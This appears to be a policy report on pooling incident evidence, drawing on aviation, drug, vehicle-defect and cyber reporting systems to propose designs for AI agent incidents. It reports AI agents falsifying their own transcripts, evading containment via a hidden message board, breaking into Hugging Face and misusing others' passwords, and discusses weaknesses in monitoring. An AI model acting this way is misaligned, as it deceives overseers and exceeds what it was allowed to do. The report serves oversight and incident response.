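In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the airline apparently did tell the Federal Aviation Administration, which didn't know what to do with the information. If so, the warning had already reached a regulator with authority over every airline.

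The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that another agency had to receive the reports, presumably because the FAA also punishes pilots, and suggested NASA. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with FAA funding, since April 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the system handles reports of unsafe events and hazards from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. Two analysts with experience working in aviation screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. The analysts combine reports about the same event while they still have the details needed to match them, then remove names and other identifying details and destroy the originals. The drawback is that nobody can later match an old report to a newly discovered record.

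People who file reports get limited protection. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the violation was unintentional, the pilot has had no other violation in five years and the pilot files the report within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports as evidence against anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

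By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 led the FAA to discover that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA planned to correct the charts. Someone had noticed the error without needing to count anything. NASA has no authority to fix anything itself, so it passed the report to the office that could.

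The reports are less useful for statistics. Fewer than 20% enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. It fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer.

### Pooled flight data and the accident record

In 2007 the FAA began pooling airlines' safety data, including measurements that aircraft record automatically, in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Automatic records don't depend on a pilot noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Airlines wouldn't share sensitive data until there were rules for protecting it and removing identities, according to FAA (2021). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, holds the data, so airlines don't have to hand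 it to their regulator or each other. By September 2020 the program covered 41 airlines, which operated about 99% of US airline flights.

This pooling probably contributed to the long period in which US airlines had few fatal accidents, but how much is unknown. The January 2025 collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Cockpit alarms, training and aircraft improved over the same decades, and there is no similar aviation system without pooled reports to compare. The reporting systems did lead to particular repairs, such as the corrected charts.

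### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which she chairs, found in the data from before the accident:

- pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in under five years;
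- airliners' collision-avoidance systems had told pilots to climb or descend about 15 times a month;
- helicopters on two nearby routes had come within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month;
- helicopters and airplanes had passed within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month.

An automated FAA system also generated 874 reports of possible risks in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and didn't normally look for pilots' voluntary reports about the same events. Controllers at this airport routinely let helicopter pilots judge their distance from other aircraft by eye, so a very close pass could be within the rules. The NTSB's analysis cites Vaughan and describes how this practice drifted in the years before the collision.

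A near collision at almost the same place in 2013 led a group of local controllers to propose moving or closing part of the helicopter route, but the FAA didn't adopt the idea. It also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term for places on the ground.

The evidence was also split between the two sides of each close call. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS. PSA, the airline involved, took part but had no access to the FAA's radar measurements of close passes. Identifying the other aircraft months later can be difficult, so the NTSB recommended telling both sides promptly, while the data still exist. The timber wholesaler in the bookkeeping example would benefit from the same kind of notice.

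This accident shows all three ways of missing a pattern. Reports were spread across several systems, helicopter operators lacked half the information about each event, and the office with access to the most data treated it as routine. Better sharing with the Army might well have helped, but giving the FAA more data probably wouldn't have unless its reviewers had changed what they were looking for.

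### How many drug reactions go unreported

Medicine relies heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells a regulator about something bad that happened to someone taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) look for patterns in these reports, with help from measures such as the proportional reporting ratio, and investigate the suspicious ones.

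About two thirds of the FDA's major drug-safety actions in 2009 relied on these reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 possible drug problems found between 1986 and 2019. Only 2.9% were based on studies of health data from whole groups of people.

Spontaneous reports can't show how many events went unreported. Measuring that takes a second, independent count, and aviation has examples. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%, so asking several parties helped both to find events and to fill in details.

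Bird strikes are easy to recognize, which probably explains much of that 91%. Reporting appears to have been lower for close calls near Reagan National. Pilots filed about 1.5 reports a month in one program, while radar showed 5.6 passes a month within 500 feet. If these were the same kind of event, the program received reports of roughly a quarter of them. This is only a rough estimate, because the two counts cover different periods and pilots also used other programs.

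Drug reactions are probably harder to report than bird strikes, because the patient was often already ill and a doctor may blame the illness. An AI agent's use of a borrowed password would probably be even harder to report.

### Asking questions of records that stay where they are

The arthritis drug Vioxx was on the market for years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes the public anger that followed and the 2007 law that required the FDA to use health records. The FDA launched its Sentinel program in 2008.

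In Sentinel, insurers and other data partners keep their own patient records but store them in a common format (Sentinel Initiative, 2024). The FDA's coordinating center sends every partner the same program, each partner runs it on its own data, and only summaries without names go back. In a hypothetical case, if one insurer reported that 12 of 40,000 people who took a drug had a heart attack, and another reported 9 of 20,000, the FDA would learn of 21 cases among 60,000 people without seeing anyone's medical history.

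Insurers also have records of people who took the drug and were fine, so this method shows how many people took it in total, which spontaneous reports do not. The Sentinel Initiative counts 128.7 million people whose records are still being updated with new data.

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, lists 784 Sentinel analyses completed since 2016. They contributed to 12 drug label changes, one withdrawal and other decisions. The FDA was negotiating Sentinel's funding at the time, so it had a strong incentive to list the system's achievements. But the small number of label changes understates Sentinel's value, since an analysis that finds no problem can also be useful.

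Sentinel has been better at checking suspicions than at finding new ones. In three recent searches for unknown side effects, including one for the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, the FDA found none. A separate trial using British doctors' records produced about 500 statistical signals, and reviewers dismissed more than 400 of them at the first check.

The FDA judged its Sentinel system inadequate for more than half of the safety concerns it considered between 2016 and 2024. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* attributes this partly to insurance claims, which often lack the clinical detail needed to identify an illness or rule out other causes. A company's ordinary logs of agent runs might have similar gaps, because they were designed for billing or debugging.

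Keeping records apart also makes them harder to link. Sentinel has 500.1 million patient identifiers from 2000 to 2024, well above the population of the United States, partly because people who change insurers may appear more than once. A distributed query can count similar events across many companies, but it can't easily link records of a single event that are split between two of them.

### The ignition switch that regulators had on file

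General Motors (GM) sold several small car models with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, for example when the driver's knee bumped the key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recalls eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had been collecting evidence about these cars since 2003. It receives complaints from owners and, under a 2000 law, requires "early warning" reports from manufacturers. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) examined how the agency had handled these complaints and reports. Before the recall, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles,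 about 15,600 field reports from GM and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries.

Many of these must have concerned other faults, but some described the switch exactly. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to NHTSA that the slightest touch on the ignition switched off the engine, and that a service manager had reproduced this with his knee.

Inconsistent labels scattered the evidence within the pool. GM filed one employee's description of the fault under engine cooling, another's under electrical problems, and a service bulletin about it under steering. NHTSA's contractors filed one owner's complaint under headlights. Manufacturers had 24 codes to choose from, for vehicles that may contain more than 15,000 parts, and NHTSA's practice was not to advise them which to use.

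One investigator, a Wisconsin state trooper, did use the pooled complaints to help explain a fatal Cobalt crash. The trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about the ignition switching off. In a February 2007 report, the trooper concluded that the switch had probably moved and kept the air bags from deploying. GM sent the report in June to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed it but neither recorded the finding.

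In September 2007 a NHTSA screener proposed investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and another GM car, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel declined in November without recording a reason. Staff later explained that the panel thought the air bags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag specialist had also argued that these cars drew complaints at about the same rate as similar ones. Comparing rates was sensible, but he compared air bag complaints, and much of the evidence about the cause was filed under other parts of the car.

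The agency was supposed to keep monitoring the problem, but the screener who had that job left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 a screener who covered engines reviewed another crash in which the air bags had failed. He told the auditors that he would have noted only issues in his own area. The faulty switch turned off engines, so it was arguably in his area, but he was reading a report about air bags. This fits Vaughan's account of structural secrecy, since specialists in one office each had part of the explanation.

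Staff also had very little time. One employee did the initial sorting of about 330 complaints a day in roughly half his working hours, which left less than a minute for each. He forwarded about 10% of all complaints but only 3% of those about the recalled cars. From 2012, GM sent most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's screening software couldn't read, and nobody noticed until after the recall. Staff had read only one of the 13 reports from that period that may have described the switch fault.

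The GM case is the strongest evidence from the four industries that pooled data fails without interpretation. The auditors didn't examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so withheld information may also have contributed to the failure. But the trooper had no access to GM's private files either, and worked from one crash, a specific question and five complaints on a public website.

More staff would have helped only partly. Some employees read the crucial documents but misunderstood them because nobody had trained them in how air bags work. The agency also had incentives not to follow up weak patterns. Officials preferred to open the investigations most likely to end in recalls, which helps explain why about 70% of those in 2011 and 2012 did.

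### Automated sharing that lost most of its members

In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service for exchanging indicators, which are technical clues about cyberattacks, such as the network address an attack came from. Participants' computers send and receive these indicators without anyone having to write a report. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for the service.

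| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The totals mostly reflect what a few contributors did. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Treating these totals as a measure of cyberattacks would wrongly suggest that attacks almost disappeared in 2022.

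The auditors partly blame CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep members. The quality of the indicators may have mattered too, because joining is hard to justify, even when it is free, if the information isn't much use. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when membership was still growing.

There is little evidence about how much the service has helped. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied. Those 10 found the service useful, but participants who don't value it were probably less likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

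### What the four industries have in common

| System | Who reports | Who analyzes | What protects reporters | Whether results return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, crew, mechanics | NASA | No names; no penalty for most unintentional violations | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database |
| Airline data (ASIAS) | Airlines | MITRE, with government and industry teams | A neutral holder; identities removed | To members, with gaps |
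| Drug reports | Doctors, patients, manufacturers | FDA | Confidential identities | Warnings and label changes |
| Sentinel | Insurers and health systems | FDA and contractors | Records stay with their holders | Warnings and label changes |
| Car defects | Manufacturers, by law; owners | NHTSA | Little for manufacturers | Recalls; complaints are public |
| Cyber indicators | Companies and agencies | CISA and each recipient | CISA needs consent to name a company to other agencies | Automatically |

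Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine industries, point out that systems for learning and systems for holding companies responsible need different designs, and that few systems manage both. The aviation and car systems illustrate the difference. NASA can promise pilots confidentiality because it doesn't punish them. NHTSA can force a recall, and some manufacturers respond by wording their reports carefully. Its staff told the auditors that certain companies write "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked about inconsistencies more than two years before the company admitted the omission in 2014, but the agency took no enforcement action until the admission.

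A legal duty to report therefore doesn't guarantee complete reports, but voluntary sharing can collapse when one contributor leaves. Returning results to contributors is also not enough to keep them participating. The cyber service returned indicators automatically and still lost about two thirds of its members between 2020 and 2024.

Wei and Heim suggest creating several channels for different kinds of reporter, as the FAA has done with at least eight voluntary programs for aviation workers. This probably brings in more reports, but somebody then has to combine the channels, as the collision near Washington shows. Wei and Heim recognize that the flow of information between systems becomes important, and in practice managing it may be the hardest part.

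### Where AI agents are different

Cars with the faulty switch stayed on the road for years, so NHTSA had more than six years after the trooper's report to act. AI developers replace their models every few months. NHTSA gets manufacturers' reports once a quarter, and PSA often reviewed collision alarms several months late. With similar delays, an AI pool might identify a problem in a model that few people still use. Counting each version separately would also make each count smaller, as inconsistent labels did in the invented pool of twenty companies.

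Old reports would still have some value, because developers often train new models in similar ways and the same problem can reappear. But a pool would need to record the exact model version, and someone would have to judge whether a finding about one model applies to the next. Part numbers make that easier to judge for cars.

Because there are few leading AI developers, a pool could cover most use of the strongest models with far fewer members than the 41 airlines ASIAS needed to cover nearly all US airline flights. But anonymity would be harder to provide, because readers could often guess which of five AI companies had sent a report, while a report from an unnamed pilot could come from any of thousands of people. One company's departure could also remove most of the data, as happened to the cyber service.

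ASRS's protection works partly because the pilot who made the mistake is often the person who reports it. An AI agent that misuses a password has no license to lose, and the person who fears the consequences of a report may be an engineer or a lawyer who never saw what the agent did. Immunity might still persuade that person to report.

The most important difference is that the other industries can usually trust their instruments. A manufacturer may word a report to hide a fire, but a flight recorder's data isn't shaped by the aim of passing an inspection. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, falsified their own transcripts. Aviation still offers a partial answer, because the radar near Reagan National recorded close passes whether or not a pilot reported them. A server log kept by an outsider can likewise record an AI agent's actions whether or not the agent reports them.

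NHTSA relied on a single person to sort hundreds of complaints a day, whereas an AI incident pool can now use AI models to read every report in full and compare it with the rest. Such models would probably have noticed that several drivers' knees had hit the key ring. But they can misread the material, as investigators at OpenAI found when they used AI agents to search transcripts, so someone who understands the system still has to check their conclusions. The pool also has a conflict of interest if the model reading the reports appears in them.

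## Proposals for pooling evidence about AI agents

The companies that build the most capable AI models already exchange some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) came out on May 12, the day RubyGems closed registration to stop a flood of packages that OpenAI's agents had probably written.

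### Sharing among developers

The Forum argues that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of findings and warnings. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and incident response means containing the event and recovering from it. A rule written for one can damage another. If telling other developers about a near miss also triggered a duty to report it, companies would share less.

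The members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorization, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act on its own. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or figures.

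An agent message board could probably qualify under the heading of autonomy, but the agreement doesn't cover the companies that deploy models or the people their agents affect. In the bookkeeping example, neither the software company nor the timber wholesaler could contribute anything. The Forum hopes to add other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but the software company and the wholesaler would still be left out.

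### Reports to a government

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, wants far more people to be able to report AI incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. A single authority would set minimum requirements and a standard classification, which agencies could adapt. CSET points to healthcare, where relying on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

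Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports only of severe, precisely defined events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting, partly because they are concerned about government capacity. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone.

Wei and Heim's comparison with pesticides is useful because pesticides also pass through a long supply chain and can harm people who never bought them. Farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and others report pesticide incidents. Wei and Heim also cite an emergency room study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped find others.

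California already has something like a system for pooling evidence on paper, with a narrow reporting duty for developers and a voluntary portal for everyone else. It lacks a reporting duty for deployers, reports detailed enough to match with one another, and someone whose job is to match them.

Governments could also tell each other about incidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). No public account so far describes anyone using the channel. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

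Each government can pass on only what it has heard. The United States has no federal AI incident law. The 2023 Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires companies to report illegal content, not intrusions by AI agents. The channel could still help if, say, an American company's agent broke into a Chinese company's systems and the Chinese company suspected that this had happened.

### Investigations after an incident

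An incident report usually describes an event without explaining it. METR proposed in July 2026 that companies log agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or closely reviewing it. According to The Decoder, METR wants answers about the behavior itself, such as whether several agents colluded, and about its cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior and whether the developer's planned fix would address that.

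One method METR suggests is an ablation test, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behavior changes. This work is slow, so METR would accept a narrower first inquiry that gives the public the basic facts.

Investigations are good at correcting misread evidence, but they can begin only after someone recognizes that an incident occurred. They are also limited by what investigators are allowed to check. Redwood Research notes that confirming OpenAI's own account was outside the scope of the August inquiry, and that OpenAI based its report partly on the investigators' findings. Agreement between the two August reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. The independent investigation agency that CSET proposes could avoid this problem if a law let it demand records.

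### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since the incident involved an experimental model that OpenAI had never released.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains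 that evaluators examine evidence privately and publish their conclusions because some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Outsiders with this kind of access sometimes interpret the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

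A British parliamentary committee has since asked Anthropic about the redactions in another METR report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to supply the missing information because it could help other developers, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The METR report wasn't about an incident, but incident evidence could contain equally sensitive details.

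OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

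OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Under one rule he quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined. This rule bears directly on structural secrecy. In June 2026, a few on-call staff knew about the message board on OpenAI's package server but the people in charge of incidents did not, and an evaluator might well have first learned of that gap in a conversation.

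Some critics doubt that any such evaluator can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which may solve the staffing problem. Its access would still depend on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors do not need the bank's consent.

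Anthropic also said that embedded evaluators can report incidents, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for how they should report their findings. METR has staff at both companies. If they saw the same odd behavior at each, they might recognize a pattern that neither developer could see alone, provided their confidentiality terms let them compare what they saw.

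In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is wary of relying on evaluators' private judgment at all. She argues that the science of these risks is too young to have settled methods for an auditor to apply. If she is right, more people need to see the evidence itself, because even an honest and well-staffed evaluator may misread it.

### Deadlines for disclosure

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed its agents' activity on the German wiki and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Existing commitments didn't clearly cover it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into either of the EU code's relevant categories,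 security breaches and serious harm.

Fried and Sabin report that, under the rules OpenAI then adopted, any employee can flag a suspected case for its safety teams to review. OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them.

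The exception covers the cases in which an outsider is most likely to hold the rest of the record. Some delay is justified because publishing the flaw in JFrog's software before JFrog could fix it would have helped attackers. But a company can warn the affected organization privately long before it tells the public, and a separate, shorter deadline for private notice would help when evidence is split between organizations.

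### Identifiers that outsiders can trace

An affected outsider often can't tell that its visitor was an AI agent, let alone whose. An identifier attached to the agent's web traffic could solve both problems. In the bookkeeping example, it might work like this:

1. The software company enters a contact address and a public key in an open register. It keeps the matching private key secret. Only the private key can produce the company's digital signature, but anyone can check a signature with the public key.
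2. When the agent starts work, the company's systems give the run a random number.
3. As each request leaves the company's network, a gateway that the agent can't control adds a label with the run number, the time, the model's developer and the wholesaler's web address. It signs the label with the private key.
4. The wholesaler's server stores the label in its log.
5. When the wholesaler notices the strange login, it checks the signature against the register and sends the label to the contact address.
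6. The software company finds the run number and opens the transcript.

The label contains no information about the bookkeeper, and another site can't claim it as its own because the signature covers the wholesaler's address. In the earlier linkage example, three clues gave odds of 74,000 to 1 that two records matched. A valid signed label would leave almost no doubt about which run sent the request. It would also name the model's developer, so the wholesaler could report the behavior to that company even if a cloud provider held the text.

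Labels cover only traffic that passes through the gateway. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a program at Modal, which would have had no reason to add a label. The London councils whose pages turned up on RubyGems would have seen visits from RubyDoc.info. An operator who wants to hide an agent can also leave the label off, so a missing label wouldn't prove that a visitor was human.

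### Questions sent to where the records are

Labels do little to reveal a pattern scattered across many companies. To find one, companies could copy the FDA's Sentinel program and search their own transcripts without sharing them. If the twenty companies in the hypothetical pool wanted to know how often one model logs in with other people's passwords, a coordinator would send them all the same search program. Each company would report how many cases it found and how many sessions it searched, and the coordinator would divide total cases by total sessions to get a rate.

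Even a count can be sensitive, since a company may not want the others to know that it had five cases. A standard technique hides the individual counts. Suppose companies A, B and C have 3, 0 and 5 cases. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B choose 40, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 62. A then reports 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, B reports 0 − 40 + 62 = 22, and C reports 5 − 17 − 62 = −74. The reports add up to 8, the correct total, and the coordinator hasn't learned anyone's count. But the total doesn't show whether all eight cases came from one company, which would suggest a problem with its setup rather than the model.

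Finding the cases is harder than adding up the counts. No database field records that a password belonged to someone else, so an AI model would probably have to read each transcript. The invented pool has ten real cases in a million sessions. If the model wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Checking them all, at ten minutes each, would take each company a little over eight hours a month. That workload is manageable, and without these checks the reported rate would be a hundred times too high.

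A more specific question could also connect records of the same event held by different parties. The coordinator could ask whether any agent had used a particular username on the wholesaler's site on a particular day, and one company would answer yes. This requires the wholesaler to come forward and the company to have kept its record of the session. Customers with zero-retention agreements could search only the records they had chosen to keep.

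### The designs against the three problems

The table compares how well these designs would handle similar events scattered among many holders, one event split between two holders, and misread evidence.

| Design | Scattered pattern | Split event | Misread evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing among developers | Partly; deployers are left out | No; affected outsiders don't take part | Partly; another developer may recognize the problem |
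| Government reporting | Yes, with low thresholds and usage figures | Only if both sides report and someone compares | Only with expert staff |
| US–China channel | Little | Possibly, if the event crosses the border | No |
| Independent investigation | Little | Yes, with access to both sides' records | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Within one developer, perhaps across several | Little | Yes, within their agreed scope |
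| Disclosure deadlines | Partly; others can compare cases | Slowly | Partly; outsiders can disagree |
| Agent identifiers | Little | Yes, for labeled traffic | No |
| Questions sent to the records | Yes | Yes, if the question is specific | No |

The two technical aids do the most to bring records together, but they don't help interpret them. Investigators and embedded evaluators can interpret evidence, but mainly evidence that one developer already holds.

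### What might have joined the 2026 records sooner

Nobody has tested these designs on the events of 2026, so the answers here are inferred from the dates. The exception is sharing among developers, because the Forum's agreement was in force throughout. There is no public account of the agreement leading anyone to connect any of the records.

Identifiers could have helped earliest. If a gateway had labeled the agents' web traffic, RubyGems could have learned on May 11 or 12 whose agents were uploading packages, and the wiki's administrator could have learned it in late May. No one at OpenAI would have had to notice anything first, but the agents' requests would have had to pass through such a gateway and the sites would have had to keep the labels.

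Asking OpenAI directly might have worked nearly as well. RubyGems had the dates, the package names and the letters "oai", but no public account shows that anyone asked OpenAI in May whether the packages were its own. It is unclear how quickly OpenAI could have answered. It admitted its role on the wiki one day after the researchers published their report in September, but this doesn't show that it could have searched its records quickly, because its leadership had already known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited by The Next Web.

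An embedded evaluator's best chance would have come around May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. An evaluator with no stake in finishing the training run might have pressed harder, but only with access to that run's records. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood employee found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in just three weeks during a later exercise. However, they were looking for weaknesses, and an evaluator in May might have been studying something else.

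If OpenAI's new deadlines had existed, they might also have helped, but they start only when someone flags the activity. The responders probably wouldn't have flagged it, because they thought the test could continue. Counting from May 26, six business days would have ended on June 3 and twelve on June 11. Counting from June 27, when responders saw the board again, the shorter deadline would have fallen around July 7, before the break-in, and the longer one around July 15, after it.

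Pooling evidence could no longer prevent the break-in by the time Hugging Face announced it on July 16. But asking the leading developers about the accounts the intruder had used might have identified OpenAI's agents that day or the next, instead of on July 20. A broader investigation could have connected RubyGems and the wiki to OpenAI in August, a few weeks before the outside researchers did.

Joining the records sooner would have prevented the July attack only if OpenAI had also changed its training or containment.

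### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who share information may fear being accused of collusion. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

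The lawsuit concerns how fast companies develop AI, which is much closer to ordinary competition than a record of a past break-in is. But some of the evidence companies would need to pool is commercially sensitive. Usage totals show how well a product is selling, and an explanation of an agent's behavior may reveal how the developer trained it. The Forum limits what members share and how they use it, partly to reduce this risk. Adding the companies' counts together while keeping each one hidden would protect their usage totals. If the companies then agreed to pause training because of what they had learned, they would be much closer to the conduct alleged in the lawsuit.

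For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to produce than a law and could list the kinds of records that companies may exchange. It wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, though, so a cautious company might still decline to share records. Clear guidance and a neutral organization to hold the data would probably be enough for incident records, but a joint decision to slow down is a harder case.

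### Sensitive logs in one place

A central store of transcripts would attract thieves, because the transcripts may contain passwords, customers' documents and usable methods for breaking into systems. Attackers already target the organizations that might hold such a store. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

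Most of the designs can work without storing all the evidence in one place. Queries can run where the records are already held, and embedded evaluators can work on the developer's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic. Working there protects the logs but gives the developer control over the evaluators' workplace. An investigator may still need full transcripts from two companies at once. Copying the few relevant ones is then safer than collecting everything in advance.

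Removing names from shared data may not be enough to protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Counts reveal much less, especially if companies withhold very small ones. To share a full transcript, a company could ask the customer's permission after finding an incident. Even if only one customer in a hundred agreed, researchers would get real cases to study, although the sample would be useless for estimating rates.

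### Too many reports, or too few logs

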